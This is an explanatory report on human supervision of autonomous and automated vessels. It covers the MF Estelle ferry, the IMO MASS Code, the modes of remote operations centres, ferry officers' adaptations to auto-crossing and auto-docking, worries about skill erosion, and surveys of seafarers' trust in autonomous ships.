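# Competing professional expertise and changing operator roles in the supervision of autonomous vessels

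## Who supervises an autonomous vessel, and what does the work consist of?

An autonomous vessel is a ship or boat that can navigate for part or all of a voyage without a person at the controls. People still supervise civilian autonomous vessels, some from a wheelhouse and some from a room ashore. Ship's officers, marine engineers and software developers all have some claim to understand this work, and companies have begun to employ remote operators, a new kind of worker, to do it from land. These groups disagree about what the work is, who is competent to do it and who is accountable for the result.

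### A crossing on MF Estelle

MF Estelle is a 12-metre electric ferry that runs between Kungsholmen and Södermalm, two islands in central Stockholm. The 700-metre crossing takes about six minutes. The Norwegian ferry company Torghatten launched the service in June 2023 as the world's first commercial autonomous passenger ferry service. The navigation software comes from Zeabuz, a spin-off from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology. The ferry carries up to 24 passengers and has a crew of one operator.

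*Reframing Procedures and Teamwork for Man Overboard (MOB) Scenarios* (Bram, Costa and colleagues, 2025) describes an ordinary crossing. The operator starts the transit. The ferry then lifts its ramp, crosses and docks, using four swivelling thrusters, one at each corner of the hull. Zeabuz divides the software's part into four steps: sense, comprehend, plan and act. Radar, cameras, ultrasonic sensors and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) supply the data. The software uses the data to build a picture of the surroundings, then works out a path and drives the thrusters.

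The operator has a small bridge cabin on one side of the deck, with windows in all directions, a chart display overlaid with radar and lidar data, and images from four cameras. During the crossing, the operator monitors the ferry and steers by hand if necessary. The operator may step in after noticing something or after getting an alert. According to Popular Science's *The world's first self-driving ferry is now in service*, when something unexpected happens, the ferry slows down, leaves more room or stops, and the operator gets an alert that someone has to decide how to proceed.

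A ferry crew does more than steer and dock, and most of the other work stays with the one person on board. If a passenger falls into the water, the operator's tasks on the company's checklist are to find the person, call the rescue services, tell the other passengers, bring the ferry close, rig a rescue sling and get the person out. A safety officer ashore is on call by telephone to help with safety rules and deal with outside parties.

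Even the name of the post varies. Torghatten calls the person an operator. The Local's report on the launch refers to a captain who oversees the craft without needing to touch the controls, and also to an onboard supervisor whom the company hopes eventually to do without. Torghatten's chief executive said the system already "sees like a captain". A captain commands, an operator runs equipment and a supervisor watches, so each title implies different knowledge and responsibilities.

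Torghatten aims for a ferry that people monitor from shore. In an October 2024 test by the Swedish research institute RISE, MF Estelle crossed a large bay and docked by itself after someone pushed a button 600 kilometres away in Norway, according to IceNews' *Sweden wraps up remotely operated electric ferry in ‘world’s first’* (2024). Costa, Bram and colleagues (2026) report in *Emergency Response for Uncrewed MASS Passenger Ferries* that the ferry still typically sails with one onboard operator and has no dedicated remote operations centre (ROC), a place away from the vessel from which people can operate some or all of its functions. To study remote operation, they covered the windows of the ferry's own bridge and had the operator work from the screens.

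### Automation, autonomy, remote operation and supervision

Automation means that a machine does a task a person would otherwise do. Ships have had it for decades, for example in autopilots that hold a heading. Autonomy is a narrower idea, which the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, defined in its *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)*. The IMO adopted the code in May 2026, and it took effect on 1 July as a non-mandatory code. Under the code, a ship becomes a maritime autonomous surface ship, or MASS, when autonomous or remotely operated technology supplements or replaces functions that the onboard crew would otherwise perform. More automation does not by itself make a ship a MASS.

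The Code calls a process autonomous if its makers have designed and verified it to determine control actions without human intervention under specified conditions. A control action may be gathering information, analysing it, making a decision or carrying it out. Autonomy therefore applies to particular functions in particular conditions. A ship could navigate autonomously in clear weather but need a human navigator in fog, while engineers on board still look after the machinery. The vessel's operational envelope describes its capabilities and limits. If the vessel can no longer stay within the envelope, it should enter a fallback state that its designers have defined in advance.

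Remote operation is a matter of place: someone operates the vessel's functions from outside it. This is independent of autonomy. A person ashore can steer a boat that has no autonomy at all, and MF Estelle crosses autonomously with its operator aboard. An older IMO scale runs the two together. As Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares (2025), in *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency*, recount, the scale has four degrees:

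1. a ship with automated processes and decision support
2. a remotely controlled ship with seafarers on board
3. a remotely controlled ship without seafarers on board
4. a fully autonomous ship

MF Estelle would probably be classed in the lowest degree because its operator is aboard, although it does more of its own navigation than a boat steered from shore. The MASS Code allows a more detailed description. For each mode of operation, the documents should list which functions are autonomous or remote, whether a human or software handles each one, who supervises it and from where. The mode can change between phases of a voyage.

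When a vessel steers itself, the human's job is to supervise it. The IMO expects the crew and remote operators who manage such a ship to be able to interpret the system's outputs, check its decisions where appropriate, and override it by taking control from the automation, which is called takeover. How closely they follow events before a takeover can vary a great deal. Zhang and colleagues distinguish a backup operator, who evaluates incoming navigational information and judges whether to take over, from a standby operator, who waits until the system requests help. The standby operator therefore has to start building a picture of the traffic after the alert, while the backup operator already has one.

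### The operating modes of a remote operations centre

*Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers* (Neurohr, Saager and colleagues, 2025) describes four modes of work in a remote operation centre. The modes come from ISO/TS 23860, an international technical specification that defines the vocabulary for autonomous ship systems.

| Mode | What the remote operator does | Example |
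|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Observes the vessel, its automation and its surroundings, looking for anything abnormal | Checking the cause of an alarm |
| Strategic control | Gives instructions to a whole fleet | Setting a fuel-saving policy |
| Tactical control | Influences the automation's short-term decisions on one vessel | Adjusting the route or speed |
| Direct control | Overrides the automation and operates the vessel's functions | Steering through a lock or up to a berth |

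Their worked example is a ship entering a harbour with an awkward layout. As the automation brings the ship towards the berth, the remote operator may adjust what the automation is doing, which is tactical control, or take over individual functions directly. Any crew on board can also take on nautical or technical tasks, so the software, the operator and the crew may all contribute to the same manoeuvre within a few minutes. The operator must also talk to the crew, the harbour office, other ships and the vessel traffic service, which monitors shipping in busy waters from shore. The operator knows the scene only through displays, sounds, haptic signals and other people's reports.

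The modes require different knowledge. Direct control is ship handling, which is familiar to a mate. Tactical control also requires understanding how the software will respond to a changed instruction, which is closer to a developer's knowledge. Strategic control resembles a fleet manager's work. Monitoring requires knowing what is normal for both the machinery and the traffic. Disagreement over who should supervise is therefore partly about which mode will take up most of the operator's day.

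Researchers who have recently studied ferries expect operators to monitor the vessels and intervene only in limited ways. *Designing a Remote Supervisory Operation Interface for Autonomous Urban Passenger Ferries* (Yang, 2026), a master's thesis on ferries in Gothenburg, argues that remote operation is supervision with limited intervention rather than continuous driving at a distance. Man and Persson, who studied future shore-based work for Nordic car ferries, likewise see operators moving from direct control towards supervision. Neurohr and colleagues, however, reserve direct control for locks and difficult berths, where the automation reaches its limits, so operators who seldom steer would have to do so in the hardest places.

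### The occupations involved

On a conventional ship, the master commands and answers for the safety of the vessel and everyone on it. The mates keep the navigational watch on the master's behalf. They keep a lookout, fix the ship's position, apply the international collision regulations and call the master when in doubt. Masters and mates know how a hull behaves in wind, current and shallow water, and they hold certificates under STCW, the 1978 convention on seafarers' training and watchkeeping. Marine engineers, who are certified under the same convention, run and repair the propulsion, electrical power and auxiliary machinery, and the chief engineer answers to the master for its condition.

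Remote operators have no comparable tradition. The IMO defines a remote operator as a qualified person whose job is to operate some or all of a ship's functions from a remote operations centre. This job can combine what used to be several posts. In the MF Estelle simulation by Costa and colleagues, one person in the makeshift centre acted as master and was responsible for navigation, safety and monitoring the machinery.

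System developers know the sensors, the algorithms and the conditions in which they have tested them. Traditionally, they have been responsible to a customer for the product, while the ship's crew has been responsible for the voyage. That division is less clear when software chooses the course, and IMO now wants whoever develops, deploys or operates such software to have mechanisms of accountability for its performance. Interface designers work between developers and operators, and know how people perceive and use information. They decide what appears on the screen, what sounds an alarm and where the override control sits, so their choices largely determine how a remote operator sees the sea.

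Pilots and vessel traffic staff also deal with the vessel, but IMO counts them as third parties, who engage with the ship without taking part in its operation. A pilot comes aboard with knowledge of local waters and advises the master on the way into port. Vessel traffic staff follow ships on radar and by radio, and inform or direct them. Both routinely assume that there is an officer on the bridge.

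The company that operates the ship is responsible for its safety management, which covers procedures, training and staffing. For a maritime autonomous surface ship (MASS), the company should also document how tasks are divided between itself, the vessel and any remote operations centre, which a separate company may run. The flag state, the country where the ship is registered, approves the vessel and the centre and sets minimum staffing for each. It can delegate certification to a recognised organisation, usually a classification society, which is a private body that surveys ships and writes technical rules for them.

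### What is in service in 2026

In *MASS Momentum*, Kei (2026), a vice president of the classification society ABS, describes a shift in focus from fully unmanned ships to a range of supervised and remotely supported operations. Passenger and car ferries such as MF Estelle keep their crews. An earlier example is the Norwegian car ferry Bastø Fosen VI, which in 2020 left the quay, crossed and docked at the press of a button. Kongsberg, which supplied the technology, said at the time that the crew would remain on the bridge as autonomy increased and would regularly make crossings by hand to keep up their skills.

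The vessels carry crews partly for legal reasons. In a thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, Grönberg reviewed the Swedish maritime code and vessel safety legislation and found 64 obstacles to remotely operated passenger ferries, including crew requirements and the role of the shipmaster.

Survey work has gone further by using vessels with no one aboard. In September 2026 the subsea cable and survey company OMS Group opened a centre in Singapore to supervise its long-range uncrewed vessels, which map routes for seabed cables. According to MarineLink's *OMS Group Opens Remote Operations Centre in Singapore* (2026), certified master mariners are in charge of the vessels. They keep a continuous watch and share the room with survey specialists, who check the data as it comes in. A month earlier, CNA's *MPA, Ocean Infinity to trial autonomous and remote marine operations* (2026) reported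 plans for trials in Singapore's port waters, where traffic is far denser than on the open sea.

Autonomous operation of large cargo ships is at the planning stage. In June 2026 ABS, the shipowner Polaris Shipping, the shipbuilder HD Hyundai Heavy Industries and the navigation company Avikus agreed to carry out a concept study of a "conditional unmanned bridge" for a very large ore carrier. MarineLink's *ABS and Partners to Develop Conditional Unmanned Bridge* (2026) describes a bridge that officers would leave only in low-risk conditions, such as open-ocean passage, while the crew stayed aboard. Polaris intends to use its own operating data, including how long people take to respond, to set limits on when the bridge can be unmanned. The partners, who have a stake in the result, expect this to be the first form of autonomous shipping to reach the market.

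### Role ambiguity

In all these arrangements, people in new or changed jobs may face role ambiguity, meaning that they are unsure what they must do, what they may decide and what they will be held accountable for.

Suppose the operator of a ferry like MF Estelle has moved ashore, leaving a host on board to look after the passengers, and the ferry slows down for a kayak. The operator's tasks are unclear if nobody has decided whether the operator should watch for kayaks continuously or wait for an alert. *Designing HMI for remote operation of urban autonomous ferries with CRIOP* (Park, Alsos and colleagues, 2025) reports that MF Estelle's screens were hard to design because the role of an operator on an autonomous ferry was undefined. The ferry had been running for more than a year when researchers held a workshop with its operator on a future remote centre. *Challenges and Opportunities in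 Remote Operations of Automated Passenger Ferries* (Park, Johnsen and colleagues, 2025) still lists who the remote operators will be, and what they will be responsible for, among the questions to address.

The host might see that the kayaker is in trouble and want the ferry to stay put while the operator wants to move off, with neither knowing who has the authority to decide. On a conventional ship, the master would decide. The IMO keeps a human master responsible for every MASS, whatever its mode of operation, but the master, the remote operator and the people on board may now be in different places and work for different companies.

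If the ferry hits the kayak, it may be unclear who is to blame. The operator may have reacted late, the alert may have come late, or the company may have given one person too many vessels to watch. IMO's principles make the master responsible for the ship and also call for accountability from those who develop and operate the software. Both principles can apply to the same collision, but they do not specify how to divide the blame.

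One of the three parts can be missing even when the other two are in place. An operator may know what to watch for and have full authority to take over, but still hesitate because nobody has said how the company will treat a takeover that proves unnecessary. A better task description would not help that operator, though it would have helped the designers of MF Estelle's screens.

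## How does a ship's officer's work change when automation steers?

Some of the earliest evidence on how automation changes a ship's officer's work comes from interviews with five operators of ferries that had recently received automated navigation systems (Veitch, Christensen and colleagues, 2022, *From captain to button-presser*). The researchers analysed the interview texts quantitatively and with Grounded Theory, a method in which researchers build categories from what people tell them instead of starting from a hypothesis. The operators described a shift from steering the ferry to backing up the system that steered it. They pressed a button to start the automation and stopped it when something went wrong. The researchers concluded that this led to boredom, loss of skill, stretched resources and less harmony in the organisation, although the automation was meant to improve performance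 and safety.

The five interviews establish that some officers experience the work this way, and suggest why. Because they rely on the operators' accounts of themselves, they cannot show how common boredom is on such ferries or how much skill anyone has lost.

The sample was small partly because very few people did this work. *Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems* (Veitch, Dybvik and colleagues, 2022) also reports interviews with five navigators, held in the summer of 2021. They are probably the same five people, so the second paper adds detail but little independent confirmation. Three of the five worked on a ferry that the researchers call the Korsvika. It had eight deck officers and was then the only ferry in the world in regular service with both auto-crossing and auto-docking. The other two worked for a different company on a ferry that the researchers call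 the Vikhammer, which had only auto-crossing. Only two of the five used the word "backup", but the researchers chose it as the name for the role because the others described much the same thing in other words.

### A crossing on the Korsvika

The Korsvika is 140 metres long and carries almost 600 passengers and 200 cars between two busy Norwegian ports in less than 45 minutes. A captain and a chief mate relieve each other over a ten-and-a-half-hour working day. The company requires two people on the bridge at all times, so while one navigator is away, a bosun comes up from the car deck to act as lookout.

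Veitch and colleagues observed how the automation fits into this routine. To leave the quay, the officer either works the thruster handles or presses a button. Once the ferry is clear, the officer presses another button to start auto-crossing, which keeps the ferry on a set route and adjusts its speed. The thruster handles then move by themselves. The captain sits back, looks out of the window and glances now and then at the radar and chart display. Near the far shore, a loud beep sounds and a recorded voice announces that docking is about to start. If the captain presses the auto-docking button, the ferry slowly docks itself. If nobody responds, it stops and holds its position some distance from the quay.

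Some of the officers call the system Betty, after its female voice. When one of them says that Betty is taking care of it, the other knows that the ferry is docking automatically, not just running on the ordinary autopilot. The nickname is useful because the ferry now has several modes and both navigators need to know which one is running.

At the time of the study, the system could not avoid collisions on its own, so the officers had to keep watching the traffic. With larger ships, they usually agreed by radio who would pass behind whom. If the ferry had to give way, the officer switched to manual, pulled back the thrusters, let the other ship cross ahead and switched auto-crossing on again, losing little time. Small boats were harder to deal with because their crews often did not know the rules and misjudged the ferry's speed, and on summer weekends there could be many such boats. The officers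 were backup operators in Zhang and colleagues' sense, because they followed the traffic throughout and judged for themselves when to take over.

Officers also took over when the automation was working as designed and no other vessel was near. One officer steered by hand in strong wind because auto-crossing let the ferry roll, and passengers could fall and hurt themselves. This officer would sail a little to the north and then a little to the south to cut across the waves. The officer could judge that auto-crossing was not good enough because they knew how the sea felt from the passenger deck.

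The officers disagreed about how much their work had changed. One said that the job was the same, except that in automatic mode "you can sit back and let the system do it". Another described going from performing something to just monitoring it. Both descriptions are accurate, because the system now did much of the steering, but the officers were just as responsible for the ferry as before, including for manoeuvres they had allowed the system to make.

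### What officers gain and what they fear losing

Asbjørn Lein Aalberg, a researcher at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology and the research institute SINTEF, led a larger field study of automated ferries. *Increased autonomy of maritime transport* describes nine days aboard Norwegian car ferries, three days on each of three connections, with crossings of roughly 10, 20 and 25 minutes. The researchers interviewed 31 people by one count and 33 by another. Norway had few ferries of this kind, so Veitch's group may have studied some of the same crews.

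The fieldwork led to two journal papers in 2024. *Does it do the same as we would?*, which Aalberg wrote with Siri Mariane Holen, Trond Kongsvik and Aud Marit Wahl, is about trust and professional identity, meaning the officers' understanding of what makes a competent seafarer. The officers trusted auto-crossing and auto-docking highly, and sometimes relied on them too much. Their trust grew gradually as they used the systems and saw them perform adequately. They judged the systems by the standards of their own profession, watching the ferry approach the quay and asking whether a good navigator would have done it that way.

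This way of testing a system only works for someone who already knows how a good navigator would do the job and is free to reject the result. Norwegian SciTech News' *Proud seafarers have strong doubts about the safety of autonomous ships* quotes Aalberg as saying that officers trust such systems because they keep control and can turn them on or off as they see fit. They see the automation as a tool.

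Officers told Aalberg that the tool helped them save time and fuel, reduced their workload, and would stop the ferry if the officer on watch suddenly fell ill. One said that when a crossing needed extra focus, everyone on the bridge could concentrate on keeping watch, because the ferry would go where it should unless it had to give way. An officer on the Korsvika admired the auto-docking because it could dock the ferry in fog with zero visibility.

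This finding and the boredom that Veitch's group found may have the same cause, although they seem at odds. Automation frees an officer from steering, which leaves attention to spare. The officer can use it to watch kayaks and sailing boats when they are about, but may have little to do with it on an empty crossing. Both findings come from interviews, so how the officers actually divided their attention is unknown.

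The officers in Aalberg's study also described what they might lose:

- **Reputation.** Passengers might wonder what the captain was doing up there, and might see the ferry sail in a way that was not good seamanship.
- **Independence.** Officers welcomed a tool, but a system that took control from them would be something else.
- **Competence.** Someone who had never sailed by hand would lack the feel for it on the day the automation failed.
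- **Pleasure.** One officer called sailing the ferry by hand, in calm or in storm, "one of the most joyful things I do", and expected more and more of it to disappear.

The ferry crews were concerned about what would be left of their work. Aalberg saw little sign that they feared losing their jobs, so better job security would do little to ease those concerns.

The other paper, *Seamanship in the Age of Automation*, is about practice and whether automation reduces practical wisdom. Some captains gave Aalberg an example of what they meant by seamanship. Under the collision regulations, one of two crossing vessels must give way and the other, the stand-on vessel, should keep its course and speed. In the captains' waters, ferries by custom gave way to large cruise ships even when the ferry was the stand-on vessel, because a ferry turns much more easily. Cruise ship crews had come to expect this,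 so a ferry captain who insisted on keeping course and speed could end up in danger.

A navigation system programmed only with the written rule would hold its course and surprise the cruise ship's crew. Developers could add the local custom to the software if someone told them about it, but the custom is informal, and officers learn it by working in those waters. Aalberg worries that automation could reduce the room for this kind of judgement, leaving officers with less discretion, fewer cues from their surroundings and less chance to learn from experience. Aalberg raises this as a question, and the ferry study cannot answer it because the officers aboard had learned their seamanship before the automation arrived and still used it every day.

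### How crews adapt the automation

*Adopt or adapt?* (Aalberg, Wahl and Lamvik, 2023) found that crews did much more than follow the machine's prompts, the role that the phrase "button-presser" suggests. This conference paper evidently comes from the same nine days of fieldwork, on six ferries belonging to two companies. It reports 33 interviewees: 19 bridge officers, nine engine crew and five deck crew. The researchers also observed the crews, including during breaks, handovers and troubleshooting.

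The shipping companies issued basic procedures for the new systems. The 10 to 15 navigators on each route then experimented until they found what they considered the best way to sail, largely regardless of what the company or the developers intended.

The navigators also experimented with the alarms. As a ferry on auto-crossing nears the quay, an alarm prompts the navigator to take over by hand or start auto-docking, if the ferry has it. If nobody acts, more alarms follow, and after a certain number the ferry stops and holds its position. The company's safety procedure required navigators to take over at any alarm. But a captain explained that if he took over at the first one, he had to remember to accelerate a little, or the ferry would change from transit mode to manoeuvring mode. He preferred to wait for the third or fourth alarm, when he could glide into the dock. He had discussed this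 with the other navigators on the route and believed they all did the same.

Crews also found a use for the emergency stop. When there was a queue at the quay, the captain normally had to hold the ferry still with constant small adjustments. On a calm evening, one crew ignored the alarms to see what would happen, and the ferry stopped and held its position by itself. After that, crews used the emergency stop in queues and in fog, which left the officers free to look around before they docked. Several shifts told the researchers this story, so it had evidently spread.

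Crews on different ferries shared much of this knowledge by telephone. The researchers were on one bridge when a charging port failed to open at the quay and the captain had to start the backup diesel engines. He rang a colleague on a sister ship to warn him, and they also discussed which of two buttons was better for starting the charging. Although the captain joked that his grandmother could have pressed the button, the choice between them affected delays and technical faults, and he had learned from experience which was better.

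Aalberg and colleagues question whether these adaptations are safe. They think waiting for the fourth alarm probably reduces the safety margin, mainly because the ferry arrives faster. They are less sure about the emergency stop. It relieved the officers at a stressful moment, which should make the docking safer, but the captain could not know everything the stop might set off in connected systems. The study includes no accident or near-miss figures to settle the matter.

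These findings make it harder to say who the expert is. The developers knew what the emergency stop was for and how it was connected to the rest of the ferry, while the officers knew that it was useful in fog. Neither group understood it fully, and the procedure to take over at every alarm did not reflect what either the officers or the researchers had learned about it.

Crews also largely ran their own training. New navigators had to complete 20 to 30 hours of familiarisation before the captain approved them to sail alone, and the captains mostly judged when someone was ready. One described putting newcomers in the chair to "see how quick they get the hang of things". Only one of the three connections required a formal course on the automated systems. The other two offered a voluntary course, which few people seem to have attended. A captain complained that the company paid too little attention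 to whether navigators understood the systems. Those who had been present when the supplier tested the systems had learned more, and the rest had to learn on the bridge.

Aalberg's doctoral thesis, *Safety Implications of Maritime Bridge Officers' Trust in Automated and Autonomous Technology* (2026), brings this work together with a survey of 2,016 bridge officers. It describes officers as shaping both the technology and their own practice, drawing on seamanship, practical knowledge and improvisation. They see existing automation as an extension of their tools. Aalberg suggests that their distrust of future autonomous ships may come partly from an unspoken worry that seamanship and professional independence will become marginal. The thesis leaves open how to balance officers' discretion against control by rule-following machines.

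This is a more active role than the one described in the 2022 interviews, but the two accounts are compatible. Officers on the Korsvika could choose when to use the automation, as could many of those Aalberg met. How much of the job is button-pressing may depend as much on how freely the company lets officers make that choice as on the technology.

### How manual skill could erode

Veitch's group and Aalberg both worry about the loss of ship-handling skill. The argument has four steps, and the evidence is much better for the early steps than for the later ones.

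Officers first start to steer by hand less often, as those on both ferries in Veitch's study reported. They used the automation on 50 to 70 per cent of the Korsvika's crossings and on nearly all of the Vikhammer's. One officer on the Vikhammer had not steered a crossing by hand for a year and a half. Officers on the Korsvika were also docking by hand less often. The Vikhammer had no auto-docking, so its officers presumably still brought it to the quay by hand, which is usually the harder part of a crossing.

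Second, officers who practise less lose some of their feel for how the vessel handles, such as how quickly it responds to the thrusters or how far the wind will push it. Officers have reported this, but nobody in these studies has measured it. A Korsvika officer said that after a lot of automatic sailing, he had to steer a couple of times "to get the feel of it again". The crew made sure to steer by hand at least twice per shift. Veitch and colleagues infer that skill may fade within days. That goes further than the evidence, because the crew's habit shows how much practice they thought wise, and they might have handled the ferry well with less. The researchers also infer, without having tested ship handling on either ferry, that the loss was greater on the Vikhammer.

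The third step is an inference. If officers judge the automation by asking what they would have done themselves, then officers who have lost their feel for the vessel have less to judge it by. They may notice late, or not at all, that an approach is slightly too fast for the wind. The officer who steered across the waves knew from experience that there was a more comfortable way to sail, but a navigator who had only ever used auto-crossing might accept the rolling as normal. Aalberg's finding about how officers come to trust the system makes this plausible, but neither research group followed officers long enough to see whether their judgement declined.

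Aalberg cites the grounding of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, after which American investigators found that the watch officers had relied too much on the bridge's automated features. The officers failed to monitor the system, but the case does not show that they had lost any skill.

In the last step, takeovers become harder, because an officer who noticed the problem late and is out of practice at handling the ship must take control in conditions that the automation could not handle. This step is also an inference. The officer who told Aalberg about lacking the feel for the ferry was imagining a colleague who had never sailed manually, and neither research group reports a takeover that went wrong for lack of practice. The ferry interviews did not measure how long takeovers take.

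The best support for this last step comes from aviation. Veitch and colleagues cite *Ironies of Automation*, in which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how machines meant to improve people's performance can weaken the abilities they need for the task. They also cite Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The autopilot handed control to the crew after a faulty airspeed reading, and the aircraft stalled. Investigators listed the lack of training in manual flying at high altitude among the causes. The comparison with ferries is loose, because those pilots had never had the training, while the ferry officers had years of practice, and a ferry that stops in the water is usually in much less danger than an aircraft that loses speed. But the officers who take over ferries in twenty years may be more like the pilots if they learn the job on vessels that already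 steer themselves.

### Keeping up manual practice

Crews keep up their skills by continuing to steer themselves. On the Korsvika, the navigators started the practice, and the company then wrote it into its procedures. Officers steer the ferry at some point during the day, and anyone back from holiday may steer for the whole shift. One officer said that nobody obliged them to use auto-crossing.

Aalberg and colleagues found a similar habit in the training of new navigators. On one ferry, the captain had a trainee sail both with and without auto-crossing, and explained that newcomers had to master the autopilot, auto-crossing and manual sailing. The company had not asked for this. The captain said, "we have decided it here on board". The researchers consider this practice one of the adaptations that make the ferry safer. It should also help new officers judge the automation, because they can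 compare it with their own manual crossings on the same ferry.

According to Veitch and colleagues, airline industry guidelines now also recommend that pilots regularly fly manually, because continuous use of automation does not strengthen their manual skills and could weaken their ability to recover an aircraft quickly. Nobody has yet tested how much practice is enough on ferries. One crew settled on twice a shift, but practice in calm weather may not prepare an officer for a failure in a gale.

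Companies install auto-crossing partly to save energy, so each crossing steered by hand for practice gives up some of that saving. An officer on the Vikhammer gave energy use as the reason for using auto-crossing on every trip. The exception he mentioned was an ambulance call, when the crew might steer by hand because saving a life mattered more than saving energy. The officers on that ferry were thus most likely to steer by hand when they were in a hurry and had a patient on board.

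## Why do officers trust autopilots but doubt autonomous ships?

The ferry officers who trusted auto-crossing did not trust ships with more autonomy. According to Norwegian SciTech News, everyone Aalberg interviewed on the ferries was sceptical about the coming changes and worried that more automation would compromise safety at sea. They were only a few dozen people, but a 2023 survey of seafarers on Norwegian ships found much the same pattern.

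### A survey of 2,016 bridge officers

In *Pride and mistrust?*, Aalberg (2024) analysed survey answers from 2,016 bridge officers, 1,789 of them Norwegian and 227 international. They ranged from newcomers to officers with more than 26 years' experience, and were among almost 6,900 seafarers who answered the survey, on which Aalberg worked with the Norwegian Maritime Authority and the consultancy Safetec. Aalberg expected officers with a strong professional commitment to trust autonomy less, because such officers value practical experience and independence, and also expected the link to vary with age.

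Respondents rated statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 5 (completely agree). Aalberg gives these examples and averages:

| Measure | Example of a statement | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in automated systems on board | "I can rely on the automated shipboard systems" | 4.08 |
| Trust in increased autonomy | "I believe that autonomous (self-driving) vessels will make seafaring safer" | 2.19 |
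| Professional commitment | "I am proud to be a seafarer" | 4.67 |

The 4.08 is the bridge officers' average, while the 2.19 covers all the seafarers, so the gap for officers alone may differ somewhat. Trust in autonomy was lowest on domestic ferries, high-speed craft, small fishing vessels, and work and service vessels.

One trust measure concerns reliance on equipment that officers already use, while the other is a forecast about safety. An officer could rely on the autopilot every night and still expect a self-driving ship to be no safer than a crewed one. The forecast measure also included the statement that more automation on board would improve safety, which applies to crewed ships too, so the low score partly reflects doubt about adding automation to ordinary ships. Officers seem to distinguish between the equipment they have and the equipment others plan to give them at least as much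 as they distinguish between automation and autonomy.

Aalberg then used multiple linear regression to estimate how officers' trust in autonomy changes with their professional commitment, holding constant their age, gender, nationality, experience, ship type, manning level, company management and trust in existing automation. Aalberg estimates that trust is 21 per cent lower for each extra point of commitment. For someone who scores 2.2 on trust, that is a drop of a little less than half a point.

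Few respondents were a whole point apart, however. The average for commitment was 4.67 out of 5, and around half of respondents gave the highest possible score for pride, so the measure cannot separate them very well. The whole model accounted for little of the variation in trust, so an officer's commitment, age, ship type and so on would only poorly predict how much that officer trusts autonomy.

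Pride also does not explain why doubt is so widespread. If officers' average trust is close to that of all seafarers, an officer whose commitment is one point below average would still score below the midpoint of 3 on trust. Commitment helps identify who doubts most, but even less committed officers seem doubtful.

The link was strongest among younger officers, which only partly supported Aalberg's expectation about age. Aalberg called the finding alarming and suggested that proud young officers may feel they have more to lose when they think about their future careers. The survey cannot confirm this because it did not track officers' careers over time.

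A survey taken once also cannot show whether professional pride makes officers doubt autonomous ships, or whether doubtful officers have become prouder of their work after years of hearing that ships will soon sail without them. To find out, researchers would have to survey the same people again over several years. Respondents may also have pictured very different ships, from a ferry with a captain on board to a freighter with no one on board. Aalberg acknowledges that with so few autonomous ships in existence, opinions may rest on rumours and vague impressions.

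### What officers want in place first

Half of the bridge officers (1,009) also wrote about safe automation in their own words. Aalberg and Trond Kongsvik analysed these answers with a structural topic model, a statistical method for sorting large numbers of texts.

The method finds words that tend to occur in the same answers, regardless of word order. If "waves", "wind" and "weather" often appear together, they may form a topic. One answer can belong to several topics, so an officer's answer about losing power in a storm with too few crew might belong to three. The model estimates how much of each answer belongs to each topic and how likely each word is within a topic. It is called "structural" because it can also relate the topics to facts about the writers, such as their age or type of ship.

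Researchers choose how many topics the model should produce, then read the most typical answers and name each topic. Aalberg and Kongsvik settled on 12, and a different number would have produced a different list. Norwegian SciTech News' *Here's why seafarers have little confidence in autonomous ships* lists the 12 topics with sample answers, which the table paraphrases.

| Topic | What officers wrote |
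|---|---|
| Reliability and human control | Automation can fail, so people who can step in must monitor it |
| Effects on important tasks | Who will do the maintenance, and who will evacuate the passengers? |
| Reliability of the technology | New technology must be almost flawless |
| Human override | Today's sensors are too unreliable to work without supervision |
| Human presence | A pre-programmed matrix is no substitute for people in completely unforeseen events |
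| Competence and awareness | Crews become less alert because they expect an alarm for everything |
| Emergencies | Crews are already too small for a crisis, and a ship may lose all power |
| Backup systems | Several separate systems should do the same job and check each other |
| Enough crew | Companies should not use automation as an excuse to cut safety staffing |
| Usable systems and training | Systems should be easy to use, repair and operate by hand |
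| Controlled introduction | Competent outsiders should assess safety and be critical of companies' proposals |
| Different conditions | In waves above four metres, an autonomous ship should take the bad-weather route as others do |

A large proportion of the answers concerned the technology, but Aalberg was surprised that many officers worried most about losing their own skills. They feared becoming mentally lazy from "just sitting there" and relying too much on the system. Norwegian SciTech News does not give the share of answers on each topic.

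Most of the answers were constructive and set out conditions for trusting autonomous ships. Officers want reliable equipment with independent backups, a simple way to take manual control, and enough trained people to deal with an emergency. They also want companies to introduce the ships gradually and sail them for a long time with people on board. Several of these conditions have little to do with steering, since even a navigation system that avoided every collision could not repair a pump or get passengers into a lifeboat.

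Two of the conditions are in tension. Officers want people to stay on board so that they can step in, but they also expect those people to become less alert and less skilled as the automation does more. Keeping a crew would therefore not remove the worry about competence.

The answers don't show how officers as a whole view autonomous ships. The researchers were looking for factors that matter for safety, which naturally brings out problems, and the half of the officers who wrote nothing may have had fewer worries. A topic model also can't test whether a worry is justified. It can show that officers write about total power failure, but not how often an autonomous ship would suffer one or how well it would cope.

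### Two meanings of "autonomy"

Officers may also doubt autonomous ships because "autonomy" already means something else in their profession. Nyce (2024) explored this idea in *An ethnographic perspective of autonomy*, using transcripts from HUMANE, a research project on the human role in autonomous shipping. The project held three workshops, starting in Trondheim in October 2018, and then ten online conversations with 12 people in 2021. Nyce describes professional autonomy as the freedom and competence to choose the right course of action in the circumstances. Mariners learn to value it during their training, and their daily work confirms its value.

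The MASS Code, by contrast, attributes autonomy to a ship's processes rather than to the officer. In both senses, autonomy means being able to decide what to do, so when the ship chooses the course, the officer no longer makes that decision.

A ship's autonomy does not always conflict with its officers' autonomy. Auto-crossing and auto-docking let the Norwegian ferries do some things by themselves without reducing the officers' freedom to decide, because the officers could refuse to use them. A ship that determined by itself when to give way, and left the officer only to watch, would reduce that freedom. This may explain why an officer who likes auto-crossing can dislike the idea of an autonomous ship, even if the same company makes both.

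In one exchange in the transcripts, a participant said that when officers had an automatic function it was "mostly off", and blamed a lack of training. Nyce thinks the more important reason is that officers will not use a function unless they can trust it and remain free to act as professionals. The Norwegian ferries give this view some support, because officers there used and trusted automation that they could turn off, even though formal courses were mostly optional. But the participant may have had quite different ships and systems in mind, and Nyce had no usage records or test results for comparing the two explanations.

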